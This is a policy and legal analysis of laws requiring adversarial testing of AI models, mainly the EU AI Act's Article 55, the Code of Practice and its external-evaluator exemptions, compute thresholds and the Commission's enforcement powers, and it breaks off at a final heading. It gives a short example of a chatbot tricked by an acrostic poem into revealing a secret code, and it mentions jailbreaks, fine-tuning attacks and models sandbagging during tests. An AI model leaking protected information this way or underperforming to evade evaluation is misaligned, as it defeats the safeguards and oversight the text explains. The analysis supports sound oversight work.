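# Legal Requirements for Adversarial Testing of AI, and Whether Compliance Can Be Verified

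## What adversarial testing is, and what a law about it has to specify

Adversarial testing, or red teaming, means trying to make an AI model or system fail, cause harm or break its rules in order to find flaws. Developers of large language models, the technology behind chatbots and AI agents, use their own staff, hired outsiders or other AI models as the attackers. Adversarial testing is one kind of model evaluation, which covers any structured test of what a model can do or tends to do.

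Since 2023 governments have been writing adversarial testing into their rules. The European Union requires it of companies that develop the most capable models. Some US states require large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, and the United Kingdom and Canada recommend red teaming in voluntary codes. These texts use much the same vocabulary, but their legal consequences differ greatly.

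### What a red team does

Suppose a supermarket runs a chatbot whose hidden instructions contain a staff discount code and an order never to reveal it. A tester asks for the code, and the chatbot refuses. It refuses again when the tester claims to be a new cashier who has forgotten the code. The tester then asks for a short poem about vegetables in which the first letters of the lines spell the code, and the chatbot writes the poem. The tester records the exact wording, tries twenty variants to see how reliably the trick works, and reports the result to the developer, who changes the system. The tester then attacks the changed version. Andrew Eichen, writing for the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, lists similar techniques from real exercises: overwhelming the system with complex content, pretending to have a harmless need, and injecting malicious code.

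*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red teaming" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces represented the enemy. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began using red teams against classified computer systems. Majumdar and colleagues criticize AI developers for keeping the attacks but dropping most of the rest of the practice. The older exercise questioned a whole plan, including whether to go ahead with it, while AI red teams mostly probe a model that already exists.

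A benchmark, by contrast, is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, so anyone can compare two models' scores. A red team chooses its next attack based on the model's last answer and produces a list of flaws, which is hard to compare with another team's list. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends combining the two methods, starting with an open-ended search for attacks, after which the developer turns a selection of the successful ones into fixed tests and reruns them.

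In a penetration test, security experts try to find and exploit weaknesses in a computer system. An AI red team may not need to break in; the discount code came out through the chatbot's ordinary text box. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), a survey from Carnegie Mellon University, reports that the security literature also distinguishes the two by scope. In that literature, red teaming means modelling an adversary and mapping the full range of vulnerabilities from that adversary's point of view.

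An auditor checks a developer's claims, records or compliance with a rule, and may never interact with the model. Feffer and colleagues repeat an older warning that people who treat a red team as an audit may hear less about possible vulnerabilities. This is a problem for legislators, because requiring red teaming by law gives a developer's engineers some reason to hope that the team finds little.

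### Two legal definitions

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) in October 2023 and President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but its definition of "AI red-teaming" is still in use. Majumdar and colleagues use nearly the same words as their working definition. The EU AI Act's *Article 55*, which has applied since August 2025, binds providers of what the Act calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk ("systemic-risk models" below).

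| | Executive Order 14110 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Core wording | "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system" | "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" |
| Purpose | To find, for example, "harmful or discriminatory outputs", unforeseen behaviour and misuse risks | "identifying and mitigating systemic risks" |
| Testers | "Most often" dedicated red teams, often together with the developer | Internal, external or both |
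| Effort | No minimum | No minimum, though protocols and tools must reflect "the state of the art" |
| Skill | No requirement | No requirement |
| Coverage | Examples of flaws, no required list | Systemic risks, no required list of attacks |
| Stopping point | None | None |

The American definition is the broader of the two. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a US policy group, noted that it covers more than security and does not necessarily require adversarial attacks, since the order says only that red teams "most often" use adversarial methods. Neither Article 55 of the EU AI Act nor its Annex XI, which lists the technical documents a provider must keep, defines adversarial testing, though the annex gives red teaming as an example. The two also differ in what is tested. A product adds filters, tools and hidden instructions to a model, and a test of the model alone can miss a flaw in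 those additions.

Neither text specifies how hard the testers must try. Feffer and colleagues list questions that a red team's organisers should answer, and most of them concern gaps in the table. How much time and computing power do the testers have, and does it match what a real adversary could use? Who is on the team, and who chose them? Do they see only the model's inputs and outputs (black-box access), or also internals such as its weights, the numbers adjusted during training (white-box access)?

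Coverage is the hardest of these to specify. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the aim of red teaming as a comprehensive view of a model's "harm surface", but says the field lacks a coherent theoretical foundation. Without agreement on what that surface includes, nobody can state what fraction of it a team has explored. The stopping point is a related problem, because stopping after forty hours of testing is a different rule from stopping after forty hours without a new finding.

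These choices change results. Feffer and colleagues examined six published exercises in which the testers were hand-picked experts, crowdworkers or language models. Some testers on a time limit kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce, and Feffer and colleagues concluded that harder areas may have gone untested. Experts generally had more open-ended time and sometimes got versions of the model without its safety guardrails. Despite these differences, all six exercises would probably count as a "structured testing effort".

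One reasonable defence of this vagueness is that a statute listing specific attacks in 2023 would have missed any developed since. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank, explains that EU legislators kept the duties broad because the technology was young, and left the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice. The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), commits signatories in many cases to "at least the state of the art". That standard rightly moves with the field, but someone still has to establish what it is at any given moment. Feffer and colleagues doubted that red teaming as the executive order described it was concrete enough to build regulation on.

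### Four questions for any such law

Whom does it cover? Who does the testing? What must the developer disclose, and to whom? Who checks?

On the second question, a law can accept tests by the developer's staff or require an external evaluator, meaning a person or body outside the developer that tests the model itself. *Recital 114* of the EU AI Act, part of the explanatory preamble, allows for either "as appropriate". Testers may also need legal protection for their work. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, treats red teaming as a legitimate activity even where it involves output that the law otherwise prohibits, provided that national law recognises such a defence.

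Developers may have to publish their test results, report them to a regulator in confidence, or disclose them to nobody. Publication lets outside experts spot weak testing, but it may also give attackers working methods. Confidential reporting avoids that risk but leaves the regulator to judge the testing with whatever expertise it has. A regulator, an auditor or a court may check compliance, though under some instruments nobody does.

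### Training compute as a threshold

Most of these laws answer the question of coverage partly with a number of floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on the kind of number that computers use for decimals. The total number of such steps that go into building a model is its training compute. According to the European Commission's guidelines, which Sayssa (2025), in *Training compute*, quotes, it is typically proportional to the number of parameters (another name for the weights) times the number of training examples. For language models a common rule of thumb is

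training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where a token is a word or a piece of one. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text comes to about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The alternative is to count hardware. Ten thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second reach 10^25 in about 29 days. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's science service, covers both methods and their weak points, among them complex model designs and training runs that a developer never declares.

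FLOP measures an amount of computation, but people often confuse it with a speed. Even the CSIS comparison describes the unit as operations "per second". The executive order used both measures, setting thresholds of 10^26 operations for a model and 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster.

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate others. California and New York set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and apply their main duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The 400-billion-parameter model would therefore fall under the European rules but not the American ones. In May 2026, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 FLOP and about fifteen between the two thresholds, using public estimates from the research group Epoch AI. These counts are probably low because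 many developers no longer publish their training compute.

Legislators use training compute as a proxy for what a model can do because a law has to establish who must test before anyone has tested, and a developer can work out its training compute in advance. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act calls compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and states that the threshold should change as algorithms and hardware improve. Better algorithms let a smaller training run produce the same abilities, so a fixed threshold gradually misses models whose abilities would once have required enough compute to exceed it. Governor Newsom of California raised a similar objection when he vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, arguing that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones. The law firm Cravath (2026) lists other possible measures, including benchmark results,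 revenue and number of users. But revenue and user numbers reveal little about a new model on the day of its release, and a benchmark result requires a test first.

### Five legal forms

Laws and official programmes bring adversarial testing about in five ways.

1. A direct duty to test. Article 55 is the main example. A covered developer that does no adversarial testing breaks the law, whatever its own policies provide.
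2. A duty to publish and follow one's own plan. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish a frontier AI framework, a document on how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The developer largely sets its own standard, and a modest plan is easier to keep than an ambitious one.
3. A duty to undergo an audit. Illinois made outside scrutiny compulsory in SB 315, whereas California and New York, as CSIS describes their final texts, only require developers to disclose whether they used it. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its plan without running a single attack.
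4. A legal defence for developers that test. Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, as first enacted in 2024, let companies point to "adversarial testing or red teaming" as a way of showing compliance, according to the IAPP. A company could skip the testing, at the price of a weaker position if the state came after it.
5. A voluntary commitment. Twenty AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in 2024. A US executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government early access to new models, and it expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

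The forms can overlap. Signing the EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but Article 55 lets signatories rely on it to show that they comply with a binding duty. A company that follows neither the code nor a European harmonised standard must show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance.

### Procedural compliance and substantive adequacy

Procedural compliance means that a developer has carried out and documented the steps required by a rule or by its own plan. Substantive adequacy means that the testing was good enough to find the serious flaws a realistic attacker would find.

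A developer can easily run a structured, documented test that has little chance of finding a serious flaw. Suppose it hires six contractors for two days, gives them the English version of a model through a text box, and files a forty-page report on their 300 attempts. The test has a structure, a dedicated team and a record, but the contractors had almost no chance of finding the model's worst flaw if it shows up only in Portuguese, after a week of patient work, or when the model controls a web browser. The language gap is realistic, since Majumdar and colleagues note that most testing of AI models remains limited to English. This would be a token exercise, meaning one with a low probability of finding a serious flaw that is present. In a thorough exercise, that probability is high. Either kind can end with the developer reporting "we found no serious flaws", whether or not the model has any,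 so a regulator can't tell from that sentence alone which kind took place.

The regulator's options for responding to the two-day exercise depend on the legal form of the requirement. Under Article 55, it could argue that the protocols fell short of the state of the art. If the law instead required the company to follow its own plan, the regulator would have a case only if the company had promised more in that plan. Conversely, a company whose engineers test hard for months but keep poor notes may fail on procedure even though its model is well tested.

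*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) reports that critics worry red teaming is "security theater", more performative than substantive. Feffer and colleagues use the same phrase for a narrower criticism. They accept that companies may use red teaming effectively in private, but object to presenting it as a cure for every risk.

More detailed rules would help up to a point. A regulator can check a specific method more easily than a general duty. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) grades policies on a scale from no mention of red teaming to comprehensive requirements with "specific methodologies and scenarios". But the scale grades the text of the policy, and a developer could run every prescribed scenario competently and still miss an attack the drafters had not thought of.

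Finding a flaw also does little good if nobody fixes it. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming is performative unless the organisation tracks the problems, fixes them and verifies that the fixes have introduced no new ones. The executive order's definition covered only identifying flaws. Article 55 also requires "mitigating" the risks, so a developer that tests well but doesn't act on the findings has not complied with the Act.

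## The European Union's duty to test

The European duty to test comes from one sentence, Article 55(1)(a) of the EU AI Act. It applies to the provider of a systemic-risk model, meaning the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Most of the detail is in the voluntary Code of Practice, so a company's practical obligations depend partly on whether it has signed the Code.

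### Article 55, phrase by phrase

The EU AI Act requires the provider to evaluate the model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools". It provides for harmonised European standards, and a provider that follows one is presumed to have met the duties the standard covers. But Annex XI, on technical documentation, lets the provider use either public protocols or other methods, as long as it describes them. Red teaming needs some of that freedom because the testers have to improvise.

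The protocols and tools must reflect "the state of the art", a term that Article 55 leaves undefined. For signatories, the code's glossary, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, defines it as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". Best practice is what the providers of systemic-risk models accept as working best. A signatory therefore has to do better than its competitors' common habits. If those habits are poor, this standard is not demanding, although the mention of research lets a regulator cite work from outside the industry.

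The provider must both conduct adversarial testing and document it. For the documentation, Annex XI requires a detailed description of the evaluation strategy, including results, criteria, metrics and the method for identifying limitations. It also requires, "where applicable", a detailed description of the measures for internal or external adversarial testing. Since every systemic-risk model must undergo such testing, "where applicable" probably means that the provider describes whichever kind it carried out. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider gives this documentation to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, when the office asks for it. Article 55(3) makes the contents confidential.

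The testing must aim at "identifying and mitigating systemic risks". The Act defines these as risks that are specific to the most capable models, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The supermarket chatbot giving away a discount code would not qualify. The code requires every signatory to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories must also look for others, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights.

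Recital 114, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, adds that providers should evaluate a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". It does not specify who decides whether internal or external testing is "appropriate".

### Which models fall under the duty

A model legally counts as a systemic-risk model if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training compute above 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption that it does. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets this condition or the provider learns that it will, so the notification can be due before training ends.

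The provider may argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. If the European Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. If it rejects the argument, the Commission explains, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. A provider that postpones testing while waiting for an answer is therefore taking a legal risk.

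The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the criteria from the Act's preamble. They include the quality or size of the training data, the number of business and end users, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it gives new reasons.

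The code's drafters worried that the threshold would catch too many models. They wrote the safety chapter assuming it would apply to 5 to 15 companies, and they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10^25 FLOP within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold or add measures of capability. The threshold in Article 51 was still 10^25 FLOP in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026. In May 2026, CSIS counted only about eighteen models above it.

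A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, that would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Removing a model's safety training usually takes a tiny fraction of that, so whoever does it has no duty under Article 55 to test the result. Developers of open-source systemic-risk models are not exempt. They have to consider such changes because the code requires safeguards robust enough for the way the developer releases the model.

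Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, adds that they need not retrain these models where that is not feasible, but must disclose and justify missing information.

### Ways of staying outside it

In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) looked for ways companies could obey the letter of the Act while defeating its purpose. They call this "avoision", meaning conduct between avoidance and evasion. One of their precedents is a 2001 Chrysler whose dimensions made it a light truck rather than a passenger car under US environmental rules. Three of the ways they describe concern the duty to test.

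- Research. The Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, and Yew and colleagues note that it does not clearly exclude commercial research. A developer might keep a powerful model in-house and call the work research. The Commission's FAQ narrows this route by treating a model as placed on the market if the company uses it internally for processes essential to a product or service for others. A model that writes the code of a commercial product arguably falls inside that description. One that only helps to design its successor is a harder case.
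- Distance from the EU. A company could run its AI abroad and pass only the conclusions to European customers, through a human employee or ordinary software. This looks difficult for a developer that wants Europeans to use the model itself, since the FAQ counts access through downloads, cloud services and programming interfaces.
- A lower category. A developer could try to keep its model out of the systemic-risk class, for instance by stopping its training just below the threshold. Yew and colleagues cite earlier work that calls compute thresholds a proxy that companies can game. The Commission's power to designate smaller models is the remedy, but the Commission has to notice them first.

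These are hypotheses, and Yew and colleagues acknowledge that they have found little documentation of such conduct so far. They infer the motive from compliance costs, citing estimates of up to €400,000 for some systems and models. For a company that spends tens of millions on one training run, avoiding delay and disclosure is probably a stronger motive than saving that sum.

### How hard signatories must test

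Under the code, signatories run lighter evaluations during development at points they choose, such as after a certain amount of training. Before release, and again when a change undermines their reasons for considering the model safe, they must carry out a full risk assessment, with evaluations governed by Appendix 3. The safety chapter mentions red teaming only as one example of an evaluation method, alongside benchmarks, simulations and others, but signatories must conduct "open-ended testing" and attack the safeguards.

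Appendix 3.1 requires rigour, which the glossary breaks down into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result is accurate in the test setting. A signatory can show it by using large samples, keeping test questions out of the training data, or repeating the test under different conditions. External validity means that the result is a fair guide to behaviour outside the test. Reproducibility means that other researchers can obtain consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. Human red teaming fits this last requirement badly because other researchers can't repeat the trial and error that led to a successful attack, even if they can replay the attack itself.

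Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation, the effort put into drawing out a model's full abilities. Testers may need to give the model more computing time, connect it to tools, rewrite their prompts or train it further. They must minimise the risk of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs worse because it is being tested. At a minimum, they must match the elicitation abilities of the relevant "misuse actors" and the setting in which people will use the model. If customers will let the model control a web browser, for example, testing it only through a text box is not enough.

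Requiring testers to match a misuser is the code's best safeguard against token testing, because it measures their effort against an attacker's rather than by time spent. But the signatory defines that attacker in its own scenarios. A developer that imagines a lone amateur with a chatbot subscription can stop testing much earlier than one that imagines a funded group of biologists. The code is more specific about attackers who try to steal model weights. Its glossary describes an operation by the equivalent of ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. It gives no such figures for the misuser that testers must match.

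Appendix 3.3 requires tests of the safeguards "under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) and fine-tuning attacks (retraining it to drop them). The more the developer's case for releasing the model relies on those safeguards, the more thorough the tests must be. A company that argues its model can't design a pathogen can therefore test its model's refusals less thoroughly than one that argues its model could but would refuse. This is sensible if the first company is right, but if it has underestimated its model's abilities, it may also test the safeguards too little.

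Appendix 3.4 covers testers' qualifications, resources and access to the model. Its examples of suitable qualifications are a PhD or equivalent experience, having developed a widely used evaluation method, or three years of relevant work. Testers need adequate computing power, staff and engineering support, partly so that they can fix software bugs that would make the model look weaker than it is. They should also get, "as appropriate", access to the model's internals and to the version with the fewest safety measures. Testing the ordinary version shows how hard the safeguards are to defeat, but testers need the other version to see what an attacker would obtain after defeating them.

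The appendix gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate testing period for most risks and methods. The imaginary exercise with six contractors, two days and a text box would do badly by this standard. The developer could still reply that 20 days is only an example, that "adequate" has no number attached, and that its chosen scenario involves an unskilled attacker. The AI Office would then have to argue about the scenario, which is at least more useful than arguing about whether a test took place.

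Appendix 3 does not mention languages. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper Microsoft sent to the German government in April 2025, objected to that draft's expectation that developers test multilingual models in all major European languages. Microsoft wanted to limit testing to the languages a provider claims to support, because tools for measuring risks in other languages were lacking. A regulator could still raise the issue under external validity, since some real misusers speak languages such as Portuguese, but it would have to make the argument itself.

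### External evaluators, and two ways to do without them

Under Appendix 3.5, qualified independent external evaluators must test the model in addition to the developer's own staff. The evaluators must have adequate access, information and time, and the developer may not store or analyse their inputs and outputs without express permission. Otherwise, the developer could train the model to resist those particular prompts without fixing the underlying weakness.

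A signatory may skip external evaluation for a particular risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Appendix 2 sets three conditions for this: the signatory must foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur, the new model must score no higher than the reference on quick benchmarks of general and risk-specific abilities, and the signatory must know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

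The exemption works reasonably well for frontier models. A developer whose model sets new records in biology can't claim that it is no more capable than an older one, so the developer must look for an external evaluator for that risk. The exemption is likely to benefit developers releasing cheaper or smaller versions of existing models. A rival's model can serve as the reference only if the developer has enough information about it, which will usually rule out closed models.

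There are two weaknesses, though. First, a developer could compare a new model with one that went on the market before the code was published in July 2025, and that older model need not have completed the code's risk assessment or been tested by external evaluators. Second, the code lets signatories disregard minor increases in ability that don't materially raise the risk. It requires a safety margin for uncertainty but has no rule against a long series of such increases, and each new model could become the reference for the next after its own full assessment.

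Benchmarks of ability also reveal little about how well safeguards hold. Two models with the same biology score would look equally safe, even if one stops refusing harmful requests when the user writes in verse. The condition on other differences covers only those that are known or that the developer has reasonable grounds to suspect. The developer's internal team may well find the problem, because Appendix 3.3 still requires it to attack the new model's safeguards. The exemption from outside scrutiny then depends on how well the internal team does that work.

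The other exemption applies when a signatory searches early but fails to find a qualified evaluator. The code gives the example of a public call open for 20 business days. After a failed search, the signatory must allow for the additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and it must explain itself to the AI Office. The code sets no minimum fee or terms for the call, and the signatory judges who is qualified. A half-hearted search could therefore end without an appointment, as an honest one could. The AI Office could tell them apart by asking who applied and why the signatory turned them down, but the code does not list this information among its reporting requirements.

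The glossary defines "independent external" fairly strictly. The evaluator must have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer or its subsidiaries and associates, and must be free from its control in reaching conclusions, which contracts and conflict-of-interest policies should help to secure. A testing firm surely becomes financially dependent on a developer somewhere between earning 5% and 80% of its income from that developer, but the code sets no threshold. It also sets no waiting period for former employees, and the developer chooses its own evaluator. The AI Office has since held a workshop on the subject, reported in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

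Measure 3.5 requires signatories that have released a model to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. Signatories must publish their criteria for choosing among applicants. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days. Several teams with different ideas may find flaws that one hired team missed, but only after the public has access to the model.

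### The dispute over mandatory external testing

Companies disputed this requirement while the code was in draft. The German parliament's Lobbyregister (2026) lists Microsoft's German subsidiary as the sender of papers on the code in February and April 2025. The April paper argued that a code making external testing compulsory went beyond the Act, because Article 55 requires evaluation without prescribing a method and recital 114 "explicitly allows providers to choose internal or external testing as appropriate". Microsoft added that few outside experts could do the work, and that nobody had yet established criteria for judging whether their tests were valid.

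In February, Microsoft's *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* had also raised practical objections. It opposed giving external evaluators "non-restrictive" access and compute budgets, and requiring a fixed percentage of engineering hours for safety. Microsoft said a fixed share could lock in current methods when companies should be developing new techniques and automated tools. SP ČR (2025), a Czech industry association, argued more generally that the code should not go beyond the Act.

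On Article 55 alone, Microsoft's reading is the better one. The article does not mention external testers, and Annex XI refers to "internal and/or external" adversarial testing. But the recital does not give the choice to the provider. "As appropriate" can equally mean that some models need external testing whether or not the developer wants it. In its February paper, Microsoft had complained that the draft's copyright rules confused recitals with enforceable duties. Its two positions do not strictly contradict each other, since it was resisting a new duty in both cases, but they do show that a recital has limited legal weight.

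A stronger reply is that signing the code is voluntary and only one way of complying, so the code can require more than the legal minimum in return for greater certainty. But CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, expected the code to indicate the depth and rigour that the regulator wants from everyone. The Commission may therefore compare a company's tests with the code even if the company declines to sign.

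The final text keeps external testing as the rule, with exceptions. Microsoft eventually signed the code, but it had proposed that the code only encourage external testing, and only when three conditions held: the model poses additional risks compared with existing ones, the company lacks the expertise to assess them, and qualified outsiders are available. The exemptions in Appendix 3.5 closely match the conditions on additional risk and available outsiders, whether or not Microsoft's proposal influenced them. The code rightly does not accept in-house expertise as a reason to avoid outsiders, because a company with that expertise still has an interest in a favourable result.

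### What the AI Office receives and what the public sees

For each systemic-risk model, a signatory gives the AI Office a confidential Model Report. Measures 7.3 and 7.4 specify what the report must include about testing, and Measure 10.2 covers what the signatory publishes.

| | Model Report to the AI Office | Published summary |
|---|---|---|
| Results | All results relevant to understanding the systemic risks | High-level description |
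| Method | Procedure, tasks, scoring and elicitation, with comparisons to human performance where applicable | No specific requirement |
| Raw material | At least five random samples of inputs and outputs per relevant evaluation, and more on request | No requirement |
| Resources | Access and other resources of internal and external testers | No requirement |
| External evaluators | Their available reports, subject to confidentiality, and the reason for choosing them | No requirement |
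| No external evaluator | Justification under one of the two exemptions | No requirement |
| Safeguards | Description of each, and its limitations | High-level description |
| When due | By the time of release | Only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks |

The report must also compare the risk from the fully elicited model with the risk when safeguards are in place. The larger the difference, the more the developer relies on its safeguards, and the harder it should have attacked them.

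Five samples are too few to show reliably whether any attacks succeeded. If 10 of 1,000 attacks succeeded, five random samples would include a success only about 5% of the time, and even a hundred would miss all ten about a third of the time. The results section should report the successes anyway. The samples are more useful for judging the testers. If all five were lazy one-line requests in English, an experienced reader could infer a good deal about the other 995. However, the developer draws the samples, so the AI Office must trust that they are random unless it asks for many more.

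The company must supply the report by the time it places the model on the market. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company may send an interim report and deliver the full version up to 15 business days late. The code does not require the company to wait for approval, so the office may start reading about a model's tests on the day customers start using the model.

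Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that the office still misses an important kind of evidence, because developers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and no rule compels them to disclose these choices as decisions. This is a fair criticism of the Act but less so of the code, since Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment, and to justify their choice of methods, for the AI Office to inspect on request. However, the office has to know enough to ask, and nothing obliges a company to treat the decision to stop testing as a key decision.

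The public gets much less. A company need not publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer, and it may remove sensitive commercial information from the summaries it does publish. CSET criticised these limits for reducing outside scrutiny. The CAIDP, an advocacy group that took part in the drafting, had already complained that the third draft was moving "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act". Companies have good reason to keep secret any attacks that work, but it is harder to see why they should also withhold the number of testing days or whether they used an external evaluator.

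### Developers that have not signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, as Reuters reported in *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines* (2025).

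A company that does not sign the code must still test. It can use a European Commission submission channel to report how it intends to comply, and the Commission assesses its arguments that its "alternative adequate means of compliance" are adequate. A non-signatory can therefore propose internal red teaming alone and defend it under recital 114, without having to fit one of the code's two exemptions. It has also not committed to filing a Model Report, though it must still keep the Annex XI documentation.

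According to Orrick, the Commission will focus on whether signatories adhere to the code. Under Article 55, signatories may "rely on" the code to demonstrate compliance. This is weaker than the "presumption of conformity" that CSET says they receive, which the article grants only for compliance with harmonised standards. The difference would matter if a company followed every measure in the code and its testing still turned out to be poor.

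The Commission promised signatories leniency during the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the duties against everyone and run its own tests. The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### High-risk systems

The Act sets separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education or medical devices. Article 15 requires these systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour. It names attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause errors. It does not expressly require adversarial testing, although a provider would struggle to show that its system resists these attacks without testing it against them. The July 2026 amendments postponed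 these rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

The high-risk rules are stricter overall than those for general-purpose models, and Yew and colleagues see this as an incentive for companies to present high-risk systems as general-purpose models. A company with a tutoring product, for example, might describe it as a general-purpose model that happens to be good at teaching. If the model stayed below the systemic-risk threshold and the Commission accepted the label, the company would avoid both Article 15 and Article 55.

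## How the European Commission can check a developer's testing

During the first year that Article 55 applied, the Commission could not compel a developer to prove that it had done any testing. The Commission can now demand test records, test the model and fine the developer. It exercises these powers mostly through the AI Office.

### From dialogue to fines

The powers form a rough sequence, and all of them apply from 2 August 2026.

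1. Structured dialogue. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 92*, the AI Office may talk to the provider about its internal testing and safeguards before asking for access to the model. This step is optional.
2. Information request. Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documentation that the provider must keep, including its description of adversarial testing, and anything else it needs to assess compliance. If a provider ignores a request, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission can send another and then fine the company for not answering.
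3. Evaluation. The Commission tests the model under Article 92, or appoints independent experts to do it.
4. Corrective measures. Under Article 93 the Commission can tell the provider to comply, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider may offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding.
5. Fines. Article 101 sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. At €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. A provider also risks a fine if it refuses access to a model or gives a misleading answer to a formal request.

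The Commission may evaluate a model to check whether its provider has complied, but only if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. Whether or not that information is sufficient, it may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a formal alert from the Scientific Panel. In both cases, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, where the member states are represented.

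A provider with excellent documentation might argue that the Commission has no ground for a compliance test because the documents are sufficient. The Commission could reply that no document can establish whether a reported result is true. The Commission's reading seems better, because otherwise it could use its testing power mainly against companies that write bad reports.

### What the Commission can ask to see

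*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, sets out the practical details. When the European Commission demands access, its decision must specify the technical means, components, conditions and deadline. The regulation lists six forms of access, each of which would let testers do something different.

| Form of access | What testers could do with it |
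|---|---|
| Programming interface (API) | Send large numbers of prompts and read the answers, as a customer could |
| Internal access | Use the model as the developer's staff do, possibly with fewer safeguards |
| Source code | Read how the filters work and what triggers them |
| Model weights | Retrain a copy to drop its refusals, or study its internal activity |
| Hosting infrastructure | Check which version is running and what surrounds it |
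| System state during use | Inspect or change the system's state partway through an interaction |

The list is open-ended, and the Commission may ask for "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". This is broader than the access the code gives external evaluators, who get access to the model's internals only "as appropriate". The access must still suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission would struggle to justify demanding the model's weights to repeat a multiple-choice benchmark.

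The decision may set minimum speeds for the testers' access, which matters because 100,000 automated attacks would take almost a week if a provider allowed only ten prompts a minute. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the testers do, much as the code restricts developers from storing external evaluators' prompts.

The regulation does not mention earlier versions of a model. Developers often change a model after release, and the Commission may want the version that the developer's own testers attacked. The Commission could argue that employees still have access to that version, but the developer might answer that the request concerns a different model.

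### What a second test would add to the documents

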